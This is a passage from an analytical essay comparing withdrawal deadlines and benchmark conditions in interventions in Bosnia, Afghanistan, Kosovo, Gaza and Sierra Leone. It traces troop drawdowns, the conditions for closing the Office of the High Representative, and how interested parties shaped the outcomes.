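| November 1996 | June 1998 | 8,500 by December 1997 | Prevent renewed war while reconstruction and reconciliation advance |
| December 1997 | None | 8,300 in July 1998, due to fall to 6,900 by October | The peace could not yet sustain itself |

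NATO's whole force fell more slowly, from about 54,000 at the start to about 35,000 in July 1998.

In March 1998 Clinton gave Congress ten conditions for withdrawal from Bosnia. They included a lasting ceasefire, a retrained police force, effective judicial reform, free elections whose results took effect, market reforms agreed with the International Monetary Fund, orderly refugee returns and full cooperation with the war crimes tribunal. NATO adopted them in May. It was easy to see whether the ceasefire was holding, but people could reasonably disagree for years about whether judicial reform was effective. The previous December, The Spokesman-Review reported that Senator John McCain had complained that Clinton was breaking a second deadline and that the benchmarks were far too vague to prevent an indefinite commitment.

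At the December press conference a journalist objected that if the benchmarks depended on the cooperation of Bosnia's parties, politicians who opposed progress could keep American troops there forever by obstructing it. Clinton replied that the parties did not have to become friendly, as long as outsiders could stop them from using state media to incite violence. He said he did not want to be hostage to Bosnians' feelings, but that the troops should stay "until we believe we've got the job done". By that standard, withdrawal depended on the judgement of the governments that had sent the troops.

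SFOR stayed until December 2004, when a European Union force of about 7,000 took over. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026) reports that the Council voted unanimously on 30 October 2026 to extend the force's authority for another 12 months. The vote came a day after a helicopter crash near Brčko killed four Italians serving with the force, according to Federalna's *UŽIVO* (2026). The force's authority expires every autumn, but the Council renews it each time, and foreign troops have now been enforcing the Dayton agreement for nearly 31 years. Bosnia's international High Representative, a civilian office, has separate conditions for closure.

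The UN ran a separate police mission in Bosnia, whose unarmed officers monitored, vetted and retrained the local police. According to Caplan and colleagues, the UN knew that the mission would end in 24 months and wrote a Mandate Implementation Plan to guide the rest of its work. The planners worked back from the closing date to determine what the mission had to finish by then. The mission closed on schedule at the end of 2002, having certified nearly 16,000 police officers, and an EU police mission took over the next day.

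Certification is an output, however, and is weak evidence that Bosnians were safer or trusted the police. The plan also could not protect the mission from disputes in the Security Council. In June 2002 the United States vetoed a routine renewal because it wanted immunity for peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court, and the Council extended the mission a few days at a time until it reached a compromise in July. Still, the planners had chosen tasks that a police mission could complete by a given day, whereas Clinton's dates for the soldiers depended on a political recovery that no army could bring about.

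### Afghanistan

On 1 December 2009 President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan and begin to bring troops home after 18 months, in July 2011. The date applied only to the start of the withdrawal, and the pace would depend on conditions. Obama argued that without a timetable the Afghan government would feel no urgency about taking over its own defence. McCain, who had criticised Clinton for replacing a date with vague benchmarks, criticised Obama for setting an arbitrary date.

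The withdrawal began in July 2011, when the United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, but the dates for completing it slipped. In 2014 Obama planned to have only a small force at the embassy by the end of 2016, but about 8,400 troops were still in the country at that point. His successor, Donald Trump, said in August 2017 that withdrawal would depend on conditions, not timetables, and sent several thousand more troops.

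On 29 February 2020, the Trump administration signed a withdrawal agreement in Doha with the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had governed most of Afghanistan until 2001. The United States would cut its troops to 8,600 within 135 days, and all foreign forces would leave by 1 May 2021. In return, the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to open talks with other Afghans on 10 March 2020.

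These conditions were weak. The Taliban had to start talks but did not have to reach a settlement, and a permanent ceasefire was only an agenda item for those talks. The published text created no neutral body to judge whether either side had complied. The Afghan government, which stood to lose most, did not sign, although the deal provided for the release of up to 5,000 prisoners it held.

The talks opened six months late and made little progress. The United States still cut its troops to 2,500 by January 2021. General Mark Milley, then the senior American officer, later testified that the Taliban had kept their promise not to attack American forces but had not fully honoured any other condition. In February 2021, a study group appointed at the request of Congress recommended that the United States postpone the May deadline and tie the final withdrawal to progress in the talks.

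President Joe Biden decided on 14 April 2021 to leave Afghanistan regardless, by 11 September, and later moved the date to 31 August. He said that the United States could not keep extending its presence in the hope of creating ideal conditions for withdrawal. He also argued that if American soldiers stayed, the Taliban would resume attacks on them and the United States would then have to send more troops.

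The Taliban captured most provincial capitals within about ten days in August and entered Kabul on the 15th. President Ashraf Ghani fled. The United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people, and a suicide bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The last American soldiers left on 30 August.

The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later identified the decision to withdraw, made under Trump and confirmed by Biden, as the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. Those forces had relied on American air power and on foreign contractors to keep their own aircraft flying, and many soldiers took the Doha agreement to mean that their side had lost. Biden's defenders reply that an army which dissolved so fast after almost twenty years of training would not have been ready after one or two more. Both points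 can be true, because the withdrawal could have caused the collapse in August 2021 even if no later date would have been safe. Milley had advised keeping about 2,500 troops, but nobody can now test whether so small a force could have held off a Taliban offensive.

### Arguments about dates

Holbrooke objected that opponents can wait out a deadline. Benchmarks are open to a similar objection. The journalist's question to Clinton described politicians who would obstruct progress instead of waiting. A fixed date helps a party that wants the mission to leave, while benchmarks can help a party that benefits from the mission's presence and can leave them unmet. It matters which of these parties has the power to wreck the peace. The Taliban kept fighting Afghan forces throughout the withdrawal rather than waiting it out.

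A second objection is that a fixed date makes a mission leave whether or not it has achieved its goals. Eastern Slavonia supports this objection as much as Afghanistan does, because Annan recommended closing the mission although Croatia had not yet met its obligations to its Serbs. The mission's main means of pressure ended when it closed. Missing a date also makes the next promise harder to believe, as Republicans told Clinton in 1997.

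Gideon Rose went further and attacked the whole habit of asking for an exit strategy. "The Exit Strategy Delusion", his article in *Foreign Affairs*, appeared at the beginning of 1998, just after Clinton had abandoned the June deadline. Rose argued that planning the departure distracts governments from deciding what they want to achieve and how. David Kampf revived the argument in 2019. According to a reply in War on the Rocks, Kampf held that leaders need not plan an exit until withdrawal is near, and should judge an intervention by whether it met its initial objectives. *Here's Why You Need an Exit Strategy for War* (RealClearHistory, 2019) takes the opposite view and treats how an intervention ends, and whether its gains last, as part of whether it succeeded.

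IFOR is a good test of this disagreement. It met its initial objectives in less than a year, so it had succeeded by Kampf's measure, but Clinton thought that leaving then would probably restart the war. The job therefore included planning for what came after the military task. Rose may not have disagreed. According to HistoryNet, he dedicated his later book, *How Wars End*, to "the victims of bad planning" and wrote it to stress the importance of planning for the aftermath. His criticism is strong against choosing a departure date first and fitting the aims to it, but weaker against Annan's proposal that the Council decide at the outset how it will recognise success.

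Rose's argument also does not address how a date is useful to people other than the planners. Croatia would not have admitted the UN administration without one, and the alternative was probably another offensive. The American Congress might not have paid for IFOR without one. The police mission in Bosnia used its closing date to decide what to finish, a decision that an open-ended mission can always put off. A date also forces someone to justify staying past it. Since 1998, nobody has had to explain why troops are still in Bosnia after a promised final year, only why they are needed for the next 12 months.

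Whether a withdrawal date holds seems to depend largely on who would suffer from a delay and what they could do about it. In Eastern Slavonia, Croatia had agreed to a maximum term, its army could take the region, and the UN force was there with its consent. In Bosnia, the one-year figure was an estimate. No party able to expel NATO insisted on it, many Bosnians feared the departure, and the governments that had promised to leave could agree among themselves to stay longer. The Taliban could enforce the Doha timetable roughly as Croatia could enforce its own, by making it dangerous to stay. The United States overran that timetable by only four months, after years of moving its self-imposed dates.

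A mission can leave on schedule without leaving a lasting peace. In Eastern Slavonia, the parties had agreed before the mission began that Croatia would govern afterwards, and Croatia already had a working state, a currency and a civil service to extend into the small region. The local Serbs had no army left, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had stopped backing their claim to a separate territory. In Afghanistan, the Doha agreement left the question of who would govern to talks that had not started, and foreign troops left before it was settled. The Serb minority in Eastern Slavonia and the Afghan government and its supporters fared worst under these timetables and had the least power to change the dates.

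## Bosnia, Kosovo and Gaza: conditions for ending outside administration

Ten years after Clinton replaced a deadline for withdrawing American troops from Bosnia with benchmarks, the governments that supervise the country's international administrator did the same for closing that office. An administrator is harder to withdraw than troops because somebody has to take over its powers. In Bosnia, Kosovo and Gaza, outside governments made the handover, or the talks leading to it, depend on local reforms. The people who had to carry out those reforms disagreed about which state the territory should belong to, or whether it should be a state at all.

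### Bosnia: the 5+2 agenda

The High Representative, a foreign official, oversees the civilian side of the Dayton agreement and can use the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and remove officeholders (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). The High Representative answers to the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that support the agreement. The Council's smaller Steering Board, which includes the United States and the main European powers, chooses the High Representative and decides when the office should close.

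In 2006 the Steering Board planned to close the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in June 2007. It then postponed the target date to 30 June 2008, according to *Maintaining Progress*, a statement on the OHR website. In February 2008 it dropped that date and set conditions instead, as Agence Europe reported in *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008).

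The Peace Implementation Council's declaration (2008) lists five objectives that Bosnia's authorities must deliver and two further conditions. Diplomats call them the 5+2 agenda.

| Requirement set in February 2008 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide state property between the state and lower levels of government in an acceptable, sustainable way | Unmet; parliament has passed no law |
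| Settle the ownership of defence property in the same way | Unmet, largely for the same reason |
| Complete the Brčko Final Award | Mostly done; the international supervisor suspended supervision in August 2012, but disputes continue |
| Fiscal sustainability, promoted through a permanent formula for sharing tax revenue and a national fiscal council | Parliament created the council in 2008; state budgets are usually late and revenue sharing is stuck |
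| Entrench the rule of law, demonstrated through a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a justice reform strategy | Bosnia adopted all three in 2008; wider reforms have stalled |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Met on 16 June 2008 |
| Receive a positive assessment from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton | The Steering Board has not given one |

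The association agreement, a treaty that prepares a country for EU membership, was the easiest condition to judge, because Bosnia had either signed it or not. It entered into force on 1 June 2015, according to the European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). The Brčko award, a 1999 arbitration, gave a northern district its own government because both halves of the country, called entities, claimed it. The entities are Republika Srpska, which is mostly Serb, and the Federation, which is mostly Bosniak and Croat.

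The rule-of-law objective has broadened over time. Under the declaration, adopting two strategies and one law would demonstrate that Bosnia had entrenched the rule of law. Bosnia had adopted all three by the end of 2008, but these were outputs, and the courts remained vulnerable. Under the same heading, OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026) covers corruption, stalled laws on the courts and judicial appointments, and Republika Srpska's refusal to appoint judges to the Constitutional Court. Read literally, the objective was met within a year, but on the broader reading Bosnia has still not met it after almost nineteen years. Nobody has told Bosnia exactly what it would have to do to meet the broader objective.

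State property is the main obstacle to closure. The dispute concerns land, forests, barracks and buildings that belonged to Yugoslavia or to its Bosnian republic. In 2005 the High Representative banned local authorities from disposing of this property until parliament passed a law dividing it. The Constitutional Court has ruled that only a state-level law can divide it, but the authorities of Republika Srpska reject the court's decisions and treat the property on their territory as their own. In November 2025 a group of legislators proposed that the state should hold the title while lower levels of government managed, used or owned what they needed for their work. The main Croat party and parties from Republika Srpska rejected the bill.

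Bosnia's constitution gives each of the three main ethnic groups ways to block decisions. BTI's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), part of a German index of democracy and governance, traces this arrangement to the wartime elites who first shared power under it. The upper house of parliament can only meet if a majority of the delegates from each group attend, so a group can halt legislation by staying away. According to OHR, every law that the lower house had recently passed was waiting in the upper house in April 2026. A minister can also obstruct decisions from inside the government. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the state finance minister, who belongs to the ruling party of Republika Srpska, held no regular meetings of the board that divides tax revenue.

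The leaders of Republika Srpska want the High Representative gone, yet they block the law that would help to close the office. Passing it would mean accepting that the state owns property they regard as theirs, and they lose fairly little by waiting. The Federation mostly obeys the ban on disposing of property, so its towns lose investment and building permits, while Republika Srpska openly ignores it. For nearly three years Republika Srpska has also blocked the quarterly adjustment of tax shares, which has cost the Federation about 120 million marks (some €61 million). Instead of bargaining, politicians in the Federation can ask the High Representative to use the Bonn powers, and some did so again in early 2026.

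The declaration is ambiguous about whether an objective would count as met if the High Representative achieved it by decree. Bosnia's authorities are supposed to deliver the objectives, but the Steering Board also asked the High Representative to take all appropriate measures to ensure that they are met. Although a decree could settle who owns the forests, it would be poor evidence that Bosnia could manage without decrees.

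The Office of the High Representative (OHR) monitors progress towards its own closure and so writes the main assessments of whether it is still needed, but the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council makes the final judgement. Outsiders can check much of what the OHR reports, such as its finding that Bosnia adopted the state budget on time only five times in 25 years. The positive assessment required for closure is harder to check because it depends on the Steering Board's opinion of the whole political situation. In its summary of the closure agenda, the OHR blames gridlock among Bosnia's main parties for the failure to complete it.

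By late 2026 the Steering Board had not decided to close the office. Russia and China have long wanted it closed. In July 2021 they proposed a Security Council resolution that would have ended it within a year, but only they voted for it and the other 13 members abstained. Western members, including the United States, traditionally refused to discuss a closing date without the 5+2 agenda, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The American position began to change in October 2025, when the United States told the Council that it was "no longer pursuing nation-building" in Bosnia and wanted local solutions.

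Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. He had been under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hina's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The Steering Board could not agree on a successor, so it appointed his American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from 1 July. The Peace Implementation Council (2026) set 14 July as its target for a permanent appointment and missed it. Missing the target left no legal gap, because Crishock kept the full powers of the office, according to Federalna's *PIC bez dogovora o novom visokom predstavniku, Crishock ostaje na čelu OHR-a* (2026). The Dayton agreement does not end the office on a set date or when its head resigns.

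Šajinović (2026) wrote in October, in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, that the larger disagreement is between Washington and European governments and has put the future of the office in doubt. Without their joint support, even a new High Representative would have little power. Most Security Council members nevertheless backed the office and its executive powers later that month. Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026) reported that when the Steering Board's political directors met in Sarajevo on 1 and 2 December, Crishock described the term of Bosnia's newly elected leaders as an opportunity to carry out the 5+2 agenda. He also called a state property law an urgent obligation. The Steering Board had made it a condition for closing the office in 2008.

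### Kosovo: standards before status

The Security Council put Kosovo under UN administration in June 1999, after NATO's air campaign forced Serbian and Yugoslav forces to leave. Resolution 1244 set up the civilian mission and a NATO-led force for an initial 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise".

Under the resolution, the mission was to build self-government, help start a political process to decide Kosovo's future status, and finally oversee the transfer of power to institutions created by a settlement. The end state was therefore a settlement, but the Council did not decide its terms. The resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, while nearly all Kosovo Albanians, the large majority of the population, wanted independence.

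Governments were not ready to take up that question in 2002. In April of that year the head of the mission, the German diplomat Michael Steiner, proposed benchmarks that Kosovo had to meet before any talks on status. The policy became known as "standards before status". By December 2003 the UN had developed it into a published document with eight standards:

- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
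- freedom of movement
- sustainable returns of displaced people, and rights for all communities
- a sound basis for a market economy
- property rights
- dialogue with the government in Belgrade
- a Kosovo Protection Corps, the civil emergency service formed largely from former guerrillas, that kept to its legal role

Meeting these standards would only have opened talks, with no promise of independence for Kosovo or an end to the UN mission. In November 2003 the United States, Russia and the main European powers agreed to review progress around mid-2005, which gave Kosovo's leaders a date to work towards.

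Kosovo's elected institutions were responsible for meeting the standards but did not control everything they needed to do so. The UN still had final authority over the police and courts. Dialogue with Belgrade required the cooperation of a government that wanted to prevent independence, and that government also influenced whether Kosovo's Serbs took part in public life. In October 2004 Serbian leaders urged Kosovo's Serbs to boycott the parliamentary election, and very few voted. The boycott hurt Kosovo's record on inclusive institutions, although the Albanian parties were not solely responsible for it.

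By then violence had damaged the policy. On 17 March 2004, after unproven reports that Serbs had chased Albanian children into a river where they drowned, crowds across Kosovo attacked Serbs, Roma and Ashkali, as well as UN property. In two days of rioting, nineteen people died, more than 900 were injured and about 4,000 fled their homes. Two weeks later the UN published its detailed plan for implementing the standards.

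The riots showed that Kosovo did not meet the standards on free movement and minority rights. If the UN had applied the policy strictly, it would have delayed talks on status. Annan asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to examine what had gone wrong, but Eide concluded in the summer of 2004 that the policy was no longer credible. He wanted the UN to concentrate on a few urgent standards, especially those protecting minorities, to give Kosovo's institutions more responsibility, and to start preparing for the talks.

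Annan then appointed Eide to carry out the promised review. Eide's report of October 2005 found that progress was uneven. Kosovo had built institutions and passed many laws, but it applied the laws poorly. The economy was weak, organised crime and corruption were serious problems, and the courts had a large backlog. Minority rights were central to the policy, but few displaced Serbs were returning, and many who had stayed did not feel safe.

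Eide nevertheless recommended starting the talks. He thought that no moment would ever be good for them, that waiting longer was unlikely to produce much more progress, and that a stalemate was also risky. The Council agreed later that month. Kosovo no longer had to meet the standards before the talks began, but work on them was to continue during the talks.

Critics of this decision argued that the rioters had achieved what the reformers could not, because the violence convinced governments that delay was dangerous. Eide's reasoning does not depend on the riots. If Kosovo's uncertain status was discouraging investment and keeping Serbs and Albanians in separate political systems, the UN was asking Kosovo to solve some of the problems that this uncertainty was helping to cause before it would address the question of status. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the governments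 that accepted his reasoning in 2005 had also seen how few troops they had to contain another riot.

The talks ended without an agreement. In March 2007 the UN envoy, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision. Russia blocked the Security Council from endorsing his proposal. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States and most EU countries recognised it, but Serbia, Russia and China did not.

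In late 2026 the UN mission was still in Kosovo, although it no longer governed. Kosovo's own institutions govern under a constitution that took effect in June 2008, and the mission mainly reports to the Security Council and tries to help the communities cooperate. The Council has never adopted a settlement or voted to end Resolution 1244. The mission still has legal authority, even though its governing powers and the standards have lapsed, because the rule that keeps it in place did not refer to either.

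### Gaza: milestones for two departures

Security Council Resolution 2803 sets an expiry date for international authority over Gaza. The Council adopted it on 17 November 2025 with 13 votes in favour and Russia and China abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan for ending the war between Israel and Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, and welcomed the Board of Peace, which Trump chairs, as a transitional administration. A committee of Palestinian technocrats is supposed to run daily services under the Board's supervision, and an International Stabilization Force is to help disarm Gaza's armed groups.

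The resolution has separate terms for the Board, the international force and the Israeli army.

| Whose role would end | Condition | Who judges | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Peace | The Palestinian Authority has "satisfactorily completed" its reforms and can "securely and effectively take back control" | Not specified | Authorised until 31 December 2027 |
| International Stabilization Force | None of its own | The Security Council, with any renewal to involve Egypt, Israel and the contributing states | Authorised until 31 December 2027 |
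| Israeli army, in most of Gaza | The force establishes control, and demilitarisation reaches agreed standards and milestones | The Israeli army, the force, the plan's guarantors and the United States negotiate them | Timeframes still to be agreed in November 2025 |
| Israeli army, in a security perimeter | Gaza is "properly secure from any resurgent terror threat" | Not specified | None |

The Palestinian Authority governs parts of the West Bank and lost Gaza to Hamas in 2007. The resolution defines the Authority's reforms by reference to "various proposals", including Trump's 2020 peace plan and a 2025 French and Saudi initiative. Under the 2020 plan, a Palestinian state would first need a new constitution, transparent finances, schoolbooks free of incitement and a disarmed population, and Israel and the United States would jointly decide whether it had met the criteria. The French and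 Saudi initiative calls for elections within a year of a ceasefire and treats a Palestinian state as the agreed goal. The resolution does not rank the two proposals or specify whether Israel and the United States would still decide if the criteria had been met. It states that conditions for a path to statehood "may finally be in place" once the reforms and reconstruction have advanced.

The Board's UN authority could also end before an approved successor is ready to take over. This would happen if the Palestinian Authority has not finished its reforms by the end of 2027 and the Council does not act. Under its own charter, the Board dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless its chairman, Trump, renews it, so he could keep it in existence after 2027 without a Council mandate for Gaza.

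More than eight months passed before the Board announced a disarmament agreement. On 30 July 2026, Trump said the agreement covered Hamas and every other armed group in Gaza, would proceed in phases and would eventually lead to an Israeli withdrawal (Psaledakis and Jones, 2026, *Trump says Board of Peace reaches Gaza disarmament deal*). The roadmap also provided for a phased withdrawal and a transfer of authority to the Palestinian committee, but it still awaited approval (Eichner, 2026, *Trump proposes Gaza roadmap*).

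The order of these steps became uncertain within days. Dominican Republic Post's *Board of Peace says no Israeli withdrawal from Gaza before Hamas disarms* (2026) reports that the Board said Israel would withdraw only after Hamas had completely disarmed. If Israel withdraws in phases, Hamas gets something in return for each step and can stop if Israel does not keep its side. If the whole withdrawal comes at the end, Hamas has to disarm first and trust Israel to leave afterwards. Withdrawing in phases is riskier for Israel, because territory is hard to retake if Hamas has hidden some of its weapons.

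In September Tony Blair, the former British prime minister and a Board official, said Hamas had agreed to dismantle its tunnels, weapons stockpiles and arms factories. *Gaza Board of Peace unveils $2.45B rebuilding push* (Eichner, 2026) reported that talks with Israel remained difficult during its election campaign. Another Board official, Josh Gruenbaum, later told Israelis to ask their own government why disarmament had not begun, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*.

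Israel then agreed to the first deployment of the stabilisation force. The Board also wanted Israel to let Palestinian police recruits travel to Egypt for training and return to Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*. On 30 November, with thirteen months of the Board's authorisation remaining, Nickolay Mladenov, who directs its work on Gaza, blamed both Hamas and Israel for the delays in remarks to the Security Council. Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) quotes him as welcoming a step that brought the Board "closer to the practical work" of disarmament and a civilian transition.

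### Clear terms and interested parties

A clear condition can still be hard to meet. Anyone can see whether Bosnia's parliament has passed a state property law, but that requirement has gone unmet for longer than most of the vague ones. Signing an association agreement with the EU was an equally clear condition, and Bosnia met it within four months because leaders on all sides wanted closer ties. Vagueness matters more when someone has to certify that a condition has been met. Kosovo's standards were so broad that governments could cite real progress or real failure to support whatever they wanted to do next.

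Those who judged whether the conditions had been met also had interests of their own. Bosnia's Steering Board works by consensus, so a few members can block the closure of the office, as they have blocked the choice of a new head. In Kosovo, Eide was independent of the local parties and frank about the failures, but the governments that received his findings could still waive the conditions. In Gaza, unusually, the Israeli army helps set the milestones for its own withdrawal. The United States is also among the parties that agree the milestones, but Hamas and the Palestinian Authority are not. Because the United States also leads the Board of Peace, it would be hard to find a neutral referee if Israel and Hamas each accused the other of missing a milestone.

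The default rules give different parties a reason to wait. In Bosnia and Kosovo, international authority continues unless someone decides to end it, which suits those who want it to stay. Bosniak politicians who rely on the High Representative to restrain Republika Srpska can keep the office without winning a vote. Serbia can point to Resolution 1244 as evidence that the UN has not accepted Kosovo's independence. In Gaza, the Board and the international force would lose their authority at the end of 2027, but the Israeli perimeter has no end date. If the process fails, the bodies meant to replace the Israeli army could have to leave before the army does.

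Failure in Gaza benefits more than one side, at least in the short term. Hamas keeps its weapons while disarmament is delayed. Israel keeps control of territory, and its longtime leader Benjamin Netanyahu, who opposes a Palestinian state, has little reason to help the Palestinian Authority qualify to govern Gaza. Those who would gain most from success, including Gaza's residents, cannot meet either condition themselves. DPPA (2026) reported that Ramiz Alakbarov, the acting UN envoy, told the Security Council in August that Gaza's recovery and the political process depended on each other.

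### The case for conditions

The first year of the 5+2 agenda offers some evidence that it worked. In 2008, Bosnia signed the association agreement, created a fiscal council and adopted the three measures on the rule of law. The EU's offer of closer ties may have mattered more than the prospect of closing the office, but the Steering Board at least told politicians which laws to pass first. Bosnia made much less progress later, when the remaining objectives required one side to give up something it valued.

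Supporters of the High Representative's office also argue that it prevents harm while the conditions for closing it are unmet. A High Representative's decision in 2022 kept state institutions funded when parliament failed to pass a budget, and another in 2025 protected them from creditors over a debt that Republika Srpska owed. *The political crisis in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a statement by the British diplomat MacNaughtan to the UN Security Council in October 2025, defended the office's role as vital and legitimate. Over the previous year, Republika Srpska had tried to ban state courts and police from its territory, and closing the office then would have removed a check on secession. Russia and China reply that foreign decrees deepen the divisions they are meant to contain. Bosnian politicians may also compromise less if they expect someone else to fund the state or break the deadlock,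 though neither side can show how those politicians would behave without that expectation.

Israel has a straightforward security argument for making its withdrawal from Gaza conditional on Hamas disarming. Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and an army that leaves before the group disarms may have to fight its way back. This argument does not justify giving Israel, as one of the two warring parties, a say in when the condition has been met.

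In Kosovo, the conditions may have protected minorities best after governments stopped using them to delay a decision on the territory's status. Ahtisaari's plan included guaranteed seats in parliament for Serbs and other minorities, new municipalities with Serb majorities, and protected zones around Orthodox monasteries. The states that supported independence made these protections a condition for ending their supervision. Kosovo's leaders wanted the supervisors to leave and had the votes to pass the necessary laws. In September 2012, four and a half years after independence, a group of 25 governments decided that Kosovo had done enough, and the civilian supervisor's office closed. Kosovo still had little control over its mainly Serb north, where many people rejected both the plan and the new state.

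## Sierra Leone and Liberia: troop reductions tied to benchmarks

Sierra Leone and Liberia each had an elected government to take over from the peacekeepers, so they had none of the disputes seen in Bosnia, Kosovo and Gaza over who should govern once the outsiders left. The open question was when each country's police and army could keep order alone. The UN withdrew its troops in stages, reviewing a list of benchmarks as it went. When the Sierra Leone mission closed in December 2005, France's representative called its drawdown a model for other operations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council commends peacekeeping mission’s contribution to Sierra Leone’s recovery* (2005).

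### Sierra Leone: from 17,500 troops to none

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel movement funded by diamonds, went to war against Sierra Leone's government in 1991. The Security Council created a peacekeeping mission in October 1999 to help carry out a peace agreement. In May 2000 the rebels took some 500 of its peacekeepers captive, and Britain sent troops to the capital, Freetown. The Council later enlarged the mission to 17,500. By January 2002 more than 72,000 fighters had disarmed, and in May the country held peaceful elections.

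Under the practice of the 1990s, the mission might have left then. But in July the Council president, British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said members regarded police and security reform as key benchmarks for reducing the mission (UN News, *Security Council members underline need to develop Sierra Leone police*, 2002). In August, Sierra Leone's president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, wrote to Kofi Annan to ask about starting a phased withdrawal.

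A United Nations press release (2002) summarises the scheme Annan proposed in September. Its key benchmark was the capacity of the police and army to take over security. The others were the reintegration of former fighters, government control of diamond mining and progress towards ending the war in neighbouring Liberia. In his June report (United Nations, 2003), Annan also listed the consolidation of state authority throughout Sierra Leone.

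Some of these benchmarks were easier to measure than others. The number of former fighters waiting for a place on a reintegration project fell from 24,000 in September 2002 to about 6,000 a year later, and the programme had finished by September 2004. The government had posted officials to every district by June 2003, but many lacked basic equipment, and low pay deterred lawyers from becoming judges. Official diamond exports reached $81 million in the first seven months of 2004, up from $42 million in the same months of 2003. This increase was a less reliable sign of government control than it appears, because miners had found new deposits and illegal mining was still widespread in 2003.

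The mission's troops, military observers and civil affairs officers gathered data on all the benchmarks. Its planners and the government used this information to decide which areas were ready for handover. They began with the quieter centre of the country and left the diamond fields, the Liberian border and Freetown until last. Observers stayed in areas that the troops had left, and a reserve force could fly back for short periods if the police or army needed help.

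The schedule also had to suit the countries contributing troops. Annan's March report (United Nations, 2003) scheduled two of the cuts for the months when a Nigerian and a Bangladeshi battalion were due to finish their tours. The next cut could also go ahead even if a benchmark had not been fully met. By September 2003 the mission had withdrawn its troops from five provincial towns, although the police had only partly carried out their plan to send more officers to such areas. Annan reported that this had not yet affected stability (United Nations, 2003).

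The later figures below come from Annan's forecasts to the United Nations (2004) and from Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Peacekeeping Force*, part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements.

| Date | Troops | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | 17,500 | Authorised maximum before the cuts |
| November 2002 | 16,900 | End of first phase |
| May 2003 | 13,074 | End of second phase |
| August 2003 | 12,311 | First step of third phase |
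| December 2004 | About 4,000 (forecast) | Change to a smaller residual force |
| February 2005 | 3,250 (forecast) | Residual force at its planned size |
| 1 December 2005 | 1,160 | Final withdrawal under way |
| 31 December 2005 | None | Mission closed |

The closing date also moved. In September 2002, Annan's worst-case scenario was for the withdrawal to finish in December 2004. In June 2003 he gave the Council the options of finishing in June 2004, December 2004 or June 2005. He recommended December 2004 because he did not expect the police and army to be ready by mid-2004 and thought a longer stay was justified only if they ran into serious difficulty or security worsened. The Council agreed in July (United Nations press release, 2003).

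Eight months later the Council, noting "major gaps" in the capacity of the police and army, decided to keep a residual force from January 2005, initially for six months (United Nations, 2004). The last extension ran to 31 December 2005 (United Nations, *Security Council extends Sierra Leone mission for final six months*, 2005), so the mission closed a year later than in Annan's original worst case.

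The extra year let the Council see how Sierra Leone's forces performed before it withdrew the UN troops backing them up. The government took primary responsibility for security throughout the country in September 2004, while thousands of UN troops were still there. By April 2005 no incident had required their support, although their presence may itself have deterred trouble.

### The police benchmark, from wording to closure

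Annan originally asked for progress in strengthening the police, without saying how much would be enough. The number of officers became the most important indicator, with a target of 9,500, the size of the force before the war. A steering committee of the police, the mission and Commonwealth advisers coordinated the work under the head of the Sierra Leone police, and Annan reported the results to the Council.

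Early in 2003 the mission checked the police payroll and found that the force might have only 6,053 officers, not the 7,000 or so reported earlier. Up to 500 were leaving each year. To reach 9,500 by 2005, the police would need as many as 1,600 recruits a year instead of the planned 1,000, and their only working training school would have to double its capacity. Britain and the UN Development Programme paid to expand the school.

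By September 2003, Annan expected the police to reach their target at the end of 2005, a year after the mission was supposed to leave, according to UN News' *Annan recommends 6-month extension of UN mission in Sierra Leone* (2003). The Council had set an exit date too early for its main benchmark to be met. In March 2004 it responded by keeping a residual force, which moved the exit closer to the date when the police were expected to reach their target.

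In his September 2004 report, Annan put the police force at 7,903 (United Nations 2004). Recruitment had continued, but the total had not grown because more than 400 officers had retired since July. He now also wanted the police to finish their planned deployments to the provinces, house their officers there and equip their units before the UN left. In December 2005, on the day the last UN troops were due to leave, the head of the mission, Daudi Mwakawago, told the Council that the police had reached 9,500.

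This was an output indicator, and a force of the same size had not prevented the war. The Council was also less strict about the quality conditions. When it set the final closing date in June 2005, the police were still seriously short of equipment and had not fully deployed in the provinces. Better evidence came in 2007, when the opposition won the presidential election and took office peacefully. Annan had predicted this election would be a major test of the security forces.

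The army less clearly met its half of the benchmark. In 2004 Annan said each brigade needed at least one fully equipped company that could reach the border within 48 hours. At the time, the army had enough working vehicles for only two companies, and units often relied on mobile phones to communicate. As the mission closed, Mwakawago still reported large funding gaps for transport and communications equipment. The benchmarks also did not cover some of the underlying causes of the war. UN News' *Sierra Leone makes progress on peace but not on issues that led to war* (2005) reported Annan's warning that youth unemployment was one of the causes still unaddressed.

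### Which mission used benchmarks first

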